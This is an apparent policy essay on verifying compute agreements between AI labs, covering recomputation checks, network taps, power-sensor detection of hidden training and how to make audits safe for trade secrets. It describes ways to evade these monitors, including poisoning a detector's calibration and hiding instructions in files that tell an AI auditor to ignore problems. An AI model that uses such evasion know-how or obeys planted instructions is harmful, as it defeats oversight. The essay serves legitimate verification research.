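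Until recently, an honest company could rerun the same AI computation and get a slightly different result. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and AI chips may add in a different order depending on how many requests they process together. A cheating company could therefore blame a mismatch on rounding. An auditor who tolerated small differences would leave room for hidden messages or unreported work.

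*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this apparent randomness was predictable. Cankaya ran models repeatedly with ordinary software and got identical results, down to the last bit, as long as the chip type, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stayed the same. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. An earlier solution forced results to match but reduced the system's speed by about 20%. Cankaya's approach only requires the company to record one more number, the batch size, each time the model runs.

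He also wrote a program that imitates several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In his tests, its results matched the chips' bit for bit, so an auditor might not need the same chips as the company. Most of the tests covered individual parts of a small, four-billion-parameter model, though one covered the whole model.

He also found that the batch size stopped affecting the result when a model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With prompts that long, a company could probably add an unreported request to the batch without leaving a trace in the rounding.

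Cankaya tested models in use, not in training. Repeating part of a large training run would be much more expensive, because thousands of chips work together on each step. A matching result would prove only that the company did the work it declared, so someone would still have to decide whether that work was allowed.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace recomputation. The company would produce a short mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly, and the auditor could check the proof without repeating the work. According to *Verde* (2025), producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, and proving one pass through a model with only 125 million parameters took more than a minute. Sampling would help here too, since at that minimum, proving one job in a million would add about 1% to the company's total computation. But current models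 are thousands of times larger than the 125-million-parameter model, so a single proof might take far too long.

### Looking for work that nobody declared

A company can pass every recomputation check if it leaves its forbidden jobs out of the log. Network monitoring is meant to catch these jobs by their traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system that works roughly as follows:

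1. Inspectors place a tap on every cable that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. An optical splitter gives the tap a copy of the signal.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the auditor. The company keeps the traffic itself.
3. The auditor chooses some of the hashes and asks for the traffic behind them.
4. The company has to produce data that match the hashes and show which declared jobs created them. Recomputation can then test the explanation.

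The system is designed to keep the results of a secret job from leaving the cluster unnoticed, so it includes a gateway that removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. It does not stop a company from running the job.

This is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, including whether the split signal would need amplifying and whether manufacturers could make enough taps that can handle the traffic. An April version of the proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover undeclared chips at other sites, so an auditor would still need the chip balance.

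A terabyte of new weights leaving a cluster would be conspicuous. But an AI company might want only a page of research findings from a forbidden experiment, and a file of a few kilobytes would be much harder to detect.

Power use provides a separate clue, and researchers have tested it on real hardware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (idle time and running a model), then tried to hide training from it in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

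These results are excellent for one chip and a small model, but may not transfer easily to a data centre. At the same false-alarm rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, so an auditor would have to find a way to combine their readings. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator that adjusts its disguise to evade detection.

He found that an operator could sabotage the detector while its alarm level was being set. When he added 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of supposedly permitted work used to set that level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to warn the auditor. Inspectors would therefore need close control over what the chip was doing during the first recording.

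A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install. The chips in a large training run compute together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

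They also tried eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

All the power data in this second study came from a simulation, so the figures are less certain than those from the H200. The method is meant to detect a large training run in a building that is supposed to be serving customers. It would be less useful where a lab openly trains models, because declared and undeclared training could produce similar patterns of power use. Labs could use such meters at sites declared as customer-only. This would improve the notice provision, since the parties would no longer have to treat every large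 data centre as a possible training site.

### What companies could use now

Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about the computing inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. On 1 December 2026, the blogger David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He thought a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would allow them to reopen.

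Labs may be able to start verification sooner than governments. Cankaya's overall design assumes two hostile states with the world's best hackers, neither of which trusts the other's chips. American labs already buy many of the same chips and rent space from one another, so they might accept a joint auditor's computer that a rival government would refuse. Hashes and sampled recomputation need little new hardware and would suit the provision on tests before internal deployment, where the auditor has to confirm which model staff are using.

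Power sensors would help less with verifying the cap on capabilities research. A sensor can distinguish training a model from running one, but using AI agents to design experiments or write training code also counts as running a model, and the power use could look much like that of customer service.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Counting compute can substitute for counting models only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability. Better algorithms weaken that link. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could match today's 10^27 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It would not have to give notice, and the run would take the whole Abilene site less than two days instead of two weeks.

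Arms control faced a slower version of this problem when the United States and the Soviet Union responded to SALT I's freeze on missile launchers by putting more warheads on each missile. Engineers had to design, test and install the new missiles, which took years and was partly visible. A lab can adopt a better training method as soon as its staff have written the code.

Companies can also gain capability by using more compute when a model is running. They can let it reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers what would happen if most of the growth in compute went into this kind of use. New capabilities could appear quickly even if the underlying model hardly improved, and a company would then have no new training run to announce.

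Forethought also considers the possibility that companies use the extra compute to create better models. A model might produce millions of attempted solutions, software would score them, and the company would train the next version on the best ones. Much of the work would then be running a model. If that happened on separate chips, a power sensor there would probably not show that it was part of training. The notice provision should therefore count the compute used to produce training data as well as the compute used for training itself.

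Daley still considers monitoring training compute defensible in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He does not think compute will remain a good measure permanently.

Labs could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, such as to a third of its previous level each year. This would keep up with the rate of improvement in the example, but it would also require notice of more and more routine runs, including some by small companies that never joined the race. Alternatively, the parties could add a second trigger that requires a company to notify the others whenever a model does much better than its predecessor on agreed tests, however little compute was used to train it. This would detect an efficient new training method, but only after the model existed.

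## Disclosure: how inspection can reveal a rival's secrets

An auditor who reads a lab's job records or repeats its training steps may learn how the lab builds its models. That fear could deter a company from signing an agreement more than the cost of the audit. Governments have worried about inspectors for the same reason, and two political scientists think this worry is the main obstacle to arms control.

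### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries keep paying for arms races that leave both sides worse off. The usual answer is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. But a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, so something else must make it reluctant. Their argument has four steps:

1. A limit on weapons lasts only if each side would probably catch the other cheating.
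2. Access that exposes cheating also exposes other things, such as a base's defences or a shortage of ammunition.
3. If those secrets are valuable enough, the inspecting side gains more by exploiting them in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement.
4. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to catch cheating without giving away too much.

Inspecting a rival to check that it is keeping a commitment can also reveal its secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their mathematical model, two sides that don't face the trade-off can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat.

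The table applies the argument to an audit of a lab's compute, with invented figures.

| What the auditor reads | Chance of catching a breach | Lead the lab would lose through leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute in each category | 40% | None |
| A description of every job | 70% | 1 month |
| All code and data | 95% | 6 months |

If the lab's rivals insist on an 80% chance of catching a breach, and the lab will risk at most three months of its lead, no row meets both conditions. The two sides could still agree if the auditor found a way to read the code without passing on its contents.

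Arms control between the world wars offers some support for the theory. The great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

The three periods that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This figure indicates how important the cases are but doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

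### What a competing lab could learn

Knowing the weak point of a missile base helps a rival mainly if the agreement collapses. But an AI lab that learns a competitor's training method could use it the next day to compete for customers, without breaking the agreement. Giving inspectors access may therefore do more harm to an AI company than to a state that opens a missile base.

The research organisation RAND counts algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, among the most valuable assets in AI. It reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months in language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A lab with 400,000 chips that learned everything a rival had discovered in a year would gain as much as it would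 from adding about 730,000 chips.

A research plan can also be valuable without the code. If a competitor learns that a lab tried ten ideas and only one worked, it can skip the other nine. Labs may also want to hide weaknesses, as Britain did. An audit could reveal that an expensive training run had failed, which a company would not want its investors to hear from a rival.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country if the sites belong to civilian firms with no role in its security. That makes sense for agreements between governments, but firms that make agreements with each other want to protect their own commercial secrets.

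### Why labs might accept the risk

AI researchers already carry knowledge between companies. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and California does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. If a lab can hire someone who worked on a rival's training method, an audit may reveal little that the lab could not learn anyway.

This is only partly reassuring, because a departing engineer usually knows one team's work well, whereas an auditor with every job record could see the whole research programme. Labs also resist losing secrets when rivals hire their staff. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation.

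A better reason for optimism is that many checks don't require an auditor to see a training method at all.

| Provision | What an auditor has to see | Risk of exposing a method |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | Dates, chips used and total FLOP | Low, although the size of a run hints at the next model |
| Cap on capabilities research | The purpose of each job, and sometimes its code | High |
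| Tests before internal deployment | Hashes, test results and dates of staff access | Low |
| Incident reporting | Logs of the incident | Usually low, but higher if it happened during training |
| Misuse safeguards | The released model's answers | Low, although the results may show how to defeat a safeguard |

Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small-scale and easy to disguise. The notice provision resembles the first ban, and the cap resembles the second. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise points out that AI research needs relatively few chips, which makes it hard to detect from outside.

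Organisations can also exaggerate their need for secrecy. During the INF negotiations, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. A lab's managers could have similar motives for calling a record a trade secret.

Baker thinks governments could reduce the secrecy problem in AI to the level the United States and the Soviet Union managed when they declared their missile bases and admitted inspectors. But his prediction depends on engineers first developing secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them.

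### Managed access at a chemical plant

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a challenge inspection can use managed access to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
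- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

If the government withholds full access to a room or object, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room or object isn't connected to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

Iraq shows why the duty to offer another kind of proof matters. The country had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

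Labs could copy several of these rules. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a large job counts as capabilities research. The lab could hide the details of the algorithm but show the job's inputs, outputs and running time. If the auditor still couldn't classify the job, the lab could let one auditor read the code on a computer with no network connection. If the lab kept refusing, rivals could treat that as a breach under the terms suggested earlier for evaluators, but they should first give the lab a chance to offer an alternative.

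Interviews are harder to limit. The convention's Verification Annex lets inspectors interview staff, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes, but a government representative attends and can object to irrelevant questions. Private interviews would make it easier for an engineer to report a breach, but also to reveal a method by accident. The agreement could limit these interviews to dates, model names and instructions from managers, and allow the auditor to pass on only facts relevant to a possible breach.

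Managed access has a basic weakness when applied to software. Inspectors can still see the size and shape of a covered machine, but they may learn almost nothing from redacted code. A cheating lab would also want to redact the lines that prove the breach.

### Information barriers: a green light or a red one

Radiation from a nuclear warhead can help to show whether it is real, but detailed measurements would also reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. The device works roughly as follows:

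1. The host puts a closed container in front of a detector.
2. A computer sealed inside the device checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium.
3. Inspectors see a green light if the object passes and a red light if it fails. They never see the measurements.

No treaty has yet used such a barrier to confirm warheads. One difficulty is that both sides have to trust the same box. The host fears that it secretly stores the measurements, while the inspectors fear that it has a hidden switch that makes it always show a green light. The two sides could build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one to take apart, but this would not rule out a flaw that both sides had missed. The test is also narrow, because a lump of plutonium could pass without being a warhead.

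American negotiators used the same idea for the missile factory at Votkinsk. They had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the inspections were replaced by a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The United States knew that some violations would still be possible but judged the risk acceptable.

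AI companies have begun to build their own barriers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), describes tests run inside cryptographically secure environments meant to prevent a model from seeing the questions in advance. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on their private data. Programmers can write software that keeps only the answer, which avoids the risk of a human inspector remembering a secret for years.

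A more flexible barrier uses an AI model as the auditor. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, put such a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. The auditor reads private files and can answer an outsider's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private, and found that it could tell the right code from the wrong code.

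An outsider could still extract a secret one question at a time, for instance by asking whether the first digit of a password is 1. Rowstron therefore limits each session to about 40 questions. There are four possible answers to each question, so a reply carries at most 2 bits and a session can leak at most 80. That is too little to steal a model, but monthly sessions would allow up to 960 bits a year. The number of bits is also a poor measure of commercial harm, because a single "true" in reply to "Does this lab train on data written by its own models?" might be worth more to a rival than a whole password.

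Rowstron's system has two other weaknesses that would matter between labs. The inspected company could hide instructions in its files for the AI auditor to ignore problems. The system can't prevent this, although it keeps a record that might expose the trick later. The prototype can also send material to a stronger outside model, such as GPT or Gemini, so if Anthropic were inspected, its secrets could end up on a competitor's servers.

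*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a related system that keeps a company's source code private but publishes the audit's settings and verdict. The verdict's meaning depends on those settings, so labs would have to agree on them in advance. Otherwise a company could choose an easy test and truthfully report that it had passed.

Sealed hardware has limits too. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on AI verification, explains that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and that the seal offers little protection against a sophisticated physical attack. The technology was also not yet practical for training or running the largest models. Between states, where relations are more hostile, Cankaya would run the recomputation checks on two sets of hardware, one trusted by each side.

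Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for sealed boxes if they become efficient enough. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the hidden data beyond whether the claim is true, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could verify claims about training. But even a perfect proof reveals that one answer, and a series of answers can reveal more than any single one.

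### Neutral inspectors who still remember

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a party is complying. Both parties would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets, because the United States reportedly used UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body, to gather intelligence.

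Governments seem to prefer neutral inspectors in tense cases. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that institutions carried out 9 of 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of all the compliance mechanisms studied. Institutions also tended to get access to wider areas, while a rival's inspectors looked more closely at particular items. The sample is small, but it suggests that labs might give a joint auditor broader access than they would give each other.

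A joint auditor's staff might later work for a lab. OpenAI's pilots already include cooling-off periods, and an agreement could make its auditors wait a year before joining any of the parties. If RAND's rate of progress continued, methods would become almost three times as efficient in that year, making much of what a departing auditor knew out of date. But knowing about a promising idea nobody else had tried could still be valuable. Long waits would also make it harder to recruit from the small pool of evaluators, unless the labs paid people during the wait.

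### What twelve monthly answers would reveal

An auditor might read thousands of a lab's job records but give rivals only a monthly yes or no on whether the lab kept capabilities research under 20% of its compute. This reveals much less than the lab would publish under VCAD.

Rivals can learn something even from a run of yeses if they combine it with what they already know. Suppose satellite images suggest that the lab has 400,000 chips like those at Abilene. At 40% of their peak speed, a fifth of them could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, or 2.5 × 10^27 in six months. After six yeses, the lab releases a model that should have taken 10^28 FLOP with the methods its rivals know. If the lab has not cheated or used other chips, its methods must be about four times as efficient. That is about 16 months of normal progress at RAND's rate. The rivals have learned that a much better method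 exists, though not how it works.

The answers reveal more if they vary. Suppose the 20% cap applies to the yearly average, so the lab can exceed it in some months. It spends 30% on capabilities research in March, April, September and October, and 12% in every other month. Its average is 18%, so it has kept its promise.

| Months | Auditor's answer to "Under 20%?" | Public event |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | Yes | None |
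| March–April | No | None |
| May–June | Yes | New model released at the end of June |
| July–August | Yes | None |
| September–October | No | None |
| November | Yes | None so far |

A competitor could guess that the lab makes a large push two months before each release, and expect the next model at the end of December. It could then bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. A guess based on one earlier cycle is weak, but a second cycle would make it much better. Such predictions could also raise the antitrust concerns about sharing future product plans.

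Quarterly answers would solve this problem. In this example, the average for every quarter is 18%, so rivals would see four yeses and no pattern. However, they might not hear about a January breach until April.

The parties should also fix the question in advance. If rivals could keep changing the threshold, they could ask whether the share was under 50%, then under 25%, and so on. Seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the share to the nearest percentage point.

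### Separating the answer from the secret

Such a system needs what Daley calls filterability. Technical design and institutional rules must both help separate the finding on compliance from everything else the inspectors could learn. The inspected party must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on a promise to ignore unrelated secrets.

Rowstron's auditor shows how both parts might work. The auditor can give only four answers, which separates the result from the files. The auditor and the company keep a linked record of every file the auditor reads, and both sign it as the audit proceeds, so neither can secretly change it later. At the end, the company receives a full account of the auditor's reasoning, encrypted so that the outsider cannot read it.

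Power sensors like those described earlier offer a simpler form of filtering. An instrument that never records the details of a training method can't leak them, although it may miss a violation that depends on those details.

Daley proposes that technical experts specify what each method can reveal, then test how much information leaks when someone repeats the questions or combines the answers with other data. For the 20% cap, labs could give outside analysts a year of trial answers, along with satellite images, job advertisements and release dates. If the analysts could predict the next release much better with the answers than without them, the auditor should report less often or after a delay.

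Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He does not name the tasks or give the amounts, and he cautions that the results do not establish filterability for a whole agreement facing a hostile state. He considers it still conjecture whether monitoring of frontier compute can meet that standard.

He also warns that better analysis makes it easier both to detect violations and to uncover secrets. An AI system that finds an illegal training run in power data might also use that data to work out a lab's research schedule. A lab that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rivals less certain and leads them to demand more access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. AI companies may be especially exposed to this because their rivals have some of the best analytical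 tools in the world.

The danger also grows after an inspection, since a rival can store the data and study it later with better models. Companies probably have less to fear from this than governments do, because training methods go out of date quickly. A military bunker's location may stay sensitive for decades, but at RAND's rate a two-year-old training method needs eight times as much compute as a current one to get the same result.

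## Adequate verification: how much detection is enough, and how soon

Every method of protecting a lab's secrets leaves its rivals less certain that it is keeping its promises, so they must decide how much doubt they can accept. Arms-control negotiators call verification adequate if it would detect a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. This standard is well short of certainty, which is unattainable for any agreement, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

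### A standard short of certainty

From the Nixon to the Carter administration, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they would catch any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time to respond effectively. In the 1980s the arms negotiator Paul Nitze said that an effective response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Christopher Ford, *FMCT Verification*, 2009). Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also catch patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger.

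Evidence can prove a violation but cannot rule out a hidden one, so verification can never make compliance certain. Some American politicians still wanted certainty. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts how a senator, bothered by the word "adequately", asked Defense Secretary Harold Brown whether his wife would be satisfied to hear that he had been adequately faithful. Brown defended adequate verification by arguing that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind". Cheating on a scale small enough to stay hidden would gain it nothing of military value, and the United States would notice larger violations in time.

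That argument works best when both sides already have large arsenals. Ford estimated in 2009 that China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons and thought that material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance. In a country with no nuclear weapons, one or two would matter a great deal.

The double bind is weaker for AI companies. A secret training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy a large site for weeks, but a few small experiments could produce a valuable new algorithm. Labs would therefore have to define what counts as a significant breach of each promise. The IAEA does something similar with its "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). The labs' equivalent could be a single undeclared run above the threshold, or a week of ordinary work with an untested model. For the cap on capabilities research,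 a significant breach would have to exceed the measurement error in the compute accounts.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept at most three.

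Both sides had changed their positions before. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20, then withdrew the offer in 1961. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four. That figure came from conversations without an interpreter between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten (US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*). Kennedy replied that even eight to ten was a large concession, since the United States had wanted between twelve and twenty.

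The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February. In April, American and British diplomats reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). By July, Khrushchev was refusing any inspections. The treaty signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, which JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says removed the need for inspectors.

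An invented example shows why nobody could choose between three and seven inspections on scientific grounds. In it, 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year, and five of them are secret tests. Visiting three tremors at random would give inspectors a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and visiting seven would give them a 55% chance. SIPRI describes two standards for how much detection is enough. Under one, the inspecting side needs to be about 90% sure of detecting a test. Under the other, a 30% risk of exposure is enough because it would deter a government from trying. Three inspections would nearly meet the second standard, but even seven would fall far short of the first.

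### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that the standard for adequate verification is a political choice within technical limits. By Daley's account of her argument, engineers can measure what an instrument misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Political leaders then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

They can also exaggerate that risk. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated the mere possibility as decisive. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. In her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that governments agreed on verification when the key players wanted an arms-control agreement and thought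 the checks would not cost too much. Players who did not want an agreement made the real difficulties worse to block it.

Her study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Later events also fit her argument. An international network of 300 sensor stations now monitors for tests, according to Mauricio Baker, yet the 1996 treaty banning all tests has not taken effect. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on test-ban negotiations, likewise blames the unwillingness of several American administrations more than any technical obstacle.

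Political unwillingness explains less about 1963. Kennedy told his envoy to seek the most comprehensive ban possible, so his demand for inspections was probably more than a pretext. The final treaty also left out the one kind of test that was hard to verify, which suggests the technical limits mattered.

AI companies could misuse doubt in the same way. A lab that disliked the compute cap could cite every conceivable hidden chip as proof that no cap is verifiable, while one that mainly wanted good publicity could accept an audit that would miss most breaches. Daley proposes testing verification methods against evasion tactics that the parties have agreed on in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. Labs could run these tests before negotiating the numbers, when they would have less reason to dispute the results.

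AI companies could start with a lower standard of verification. Mauricio Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. But he warns that weak checks can encourage cheating, partly because a party that expects others to cheat may cheat first.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose the labs declare 20 sites between them, and an auditor inspects four at random in each round. If one site is in breach, the chance of finding it in a given round is 4/20, or 20%. The chance of missing it in five independent rounds is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of finding it at least once is about 67%.

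A larger breach is easier to find, which is the double bind. With two sites in breach, the chance of detection rises to 37% in one round and 90% over five. The auditor could instead visit four new sites each time and cover all 20 in five rounds. But a company would then know that a visited site was safe from further inspection, and could move the forbidden work there.

Whether 67% is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the gain that it keeps if nobody detects the breach, *L* the loss that it suffers if caught, and *p* the probability of detection. Its average result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This falls below zero, so that cheating does not pay, when:

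***p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)**

If *G* is $10 billion and *L* is $2 billion, *p* has to exceed 83%. If *L* is also $10 billion, *p* only has to exceed 50%. In the example with one site in breach, the auditor would need nine rounds to pass 83% but only four to pass 50%. A larger penalty can therefore replace some inspections, as long as the company believes it will have to pay.

The formula assumes that a company caught cheating keeps none of its gain. This is unrealistic if the company's researchers have already learned something useful from the breach. If the company keeps half of a $10 billion gain, it still comes out $3 billion ahead after paying a $2 billion penalty, so even certain detection would not deter it. With a $10 billion penalty, the probability of detection needed to deter it rises from 50% to 67%.

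The formula also leaves out several things that would affect a real decision. A company acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too low. If its executives think the winner of the race will dominate the world economy, *G* could be far more than $10 billion, and deterring them might take a larger penalty than any court would enforce. False alarms matter too, because a company that expects to be punished even when innocent has less reason to comply. SIPRI considers game-theory models much too simple for real verification problems. The formula is still useful for comparing penalties with inspections, but it doesn't justify using 83% as a target.

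### How soon detection has to come

The IAEA bases its timetable on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built the necessary facilities and prepared everything else. The agency's detection time should roughly match this conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The table compares the IAEA's conversion times with its traditional goals for detecting a sudden diversion.

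| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goal for metal is too slow even if the agency meets it, since a country could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the deadline. The agency may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

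AI has no fixed conversion time, but its pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much a delay in detection would matter. METR reports rapid improvement in the abilities that models need for AI research. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly audits and about tenfold over a year.

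A company that cheats gains only the difference between its progress and that of the companies that comply. If an agreement halved the pace, a company that secretly continued at full speed for three months would finish with a time horizon about a third longer than its rivals'. The rivals would need three more months at the agreed pace to catch up. These figures depend on the assumed doubling time, and a particular company could gain more or less.

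Quarterly audits would often take longer than three months to reveal a breach. If a breach starts at a random time, the next audit is on average six weeks away. If each audit has a 50% chance of finding a continuing breach, the average delay is four and a half months. If the chance is 20%, as in the example of the 20 sites, the average is more than a year.

An auditor who checked only current activity could miss a six-week breach. Complete logs would reveal it eventually, but by then an untested model would have been writing code for six weeks. Similarly, a site like Stargate Abilene could finish six training runs of 10^27 FLOP between quarterly audits. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning.

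The labs could therefore set a separate detection time for each promise.

| Provision | When the cheat has secured most of the benefit | Suggested detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | When the run ends, possibly within two weeks | A few days |
| Cap on capabilities research | Gradually, as the results accumulate | One month |
| Tests before internal deployment | From the first days of use, as the model speeds up other work | A few days |
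| Incident reporting | Once rivals have missed the chance to protect themselves | One or two days |
| Misuse safeguards | At release, permanently if the company publishes the weights | Before release |

Periodic audits could meet only the one-month target, and only if they became monthly. The other targets require either records that an auditor can read as they are created or an evaluator on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a similar arrangement for an agreement between states, with inspectors who would work beside lab and data-centre staff and could question them.

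### Responding before the benefit is secure

Early detection helps only if the other companies can do something about the breach. The arms-control specialist Edward Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification systems, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Companies can respond in four main ways.

| Response | How soon it could take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
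| Publicity | Within a day, if the auditor is free to publish | The company may deny the finding, and customers may not care |
| Damages | Often more than a year for a final award | The company keeps its lead in the meantime |
| Matching withdrawal | Immediately on paper, within weeks in practice | It ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to provide |
| Referral to government | Days for a warning, months for a formal penalty | Officials may have no power to act if the breach is legal |

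A breach can be publicized before the company has secured the benefit from it, but publicity doesn't take that benefit away. The prospect of damages can deter a company from breaching, though damages themselves come too late to stop a breach. Referral to authorities works best when the breach also breaks a law.

Matching withdrawal can quickly reduce a cheating lab's advantage, but it would end the agreement's safety benefit at the first breach. Suppose six labs of equal size agree to a 15% cap and one uses 21%. If the other five also use 21%, the first lab's relative advantage shrinks, but the total excess becomes six times as large.

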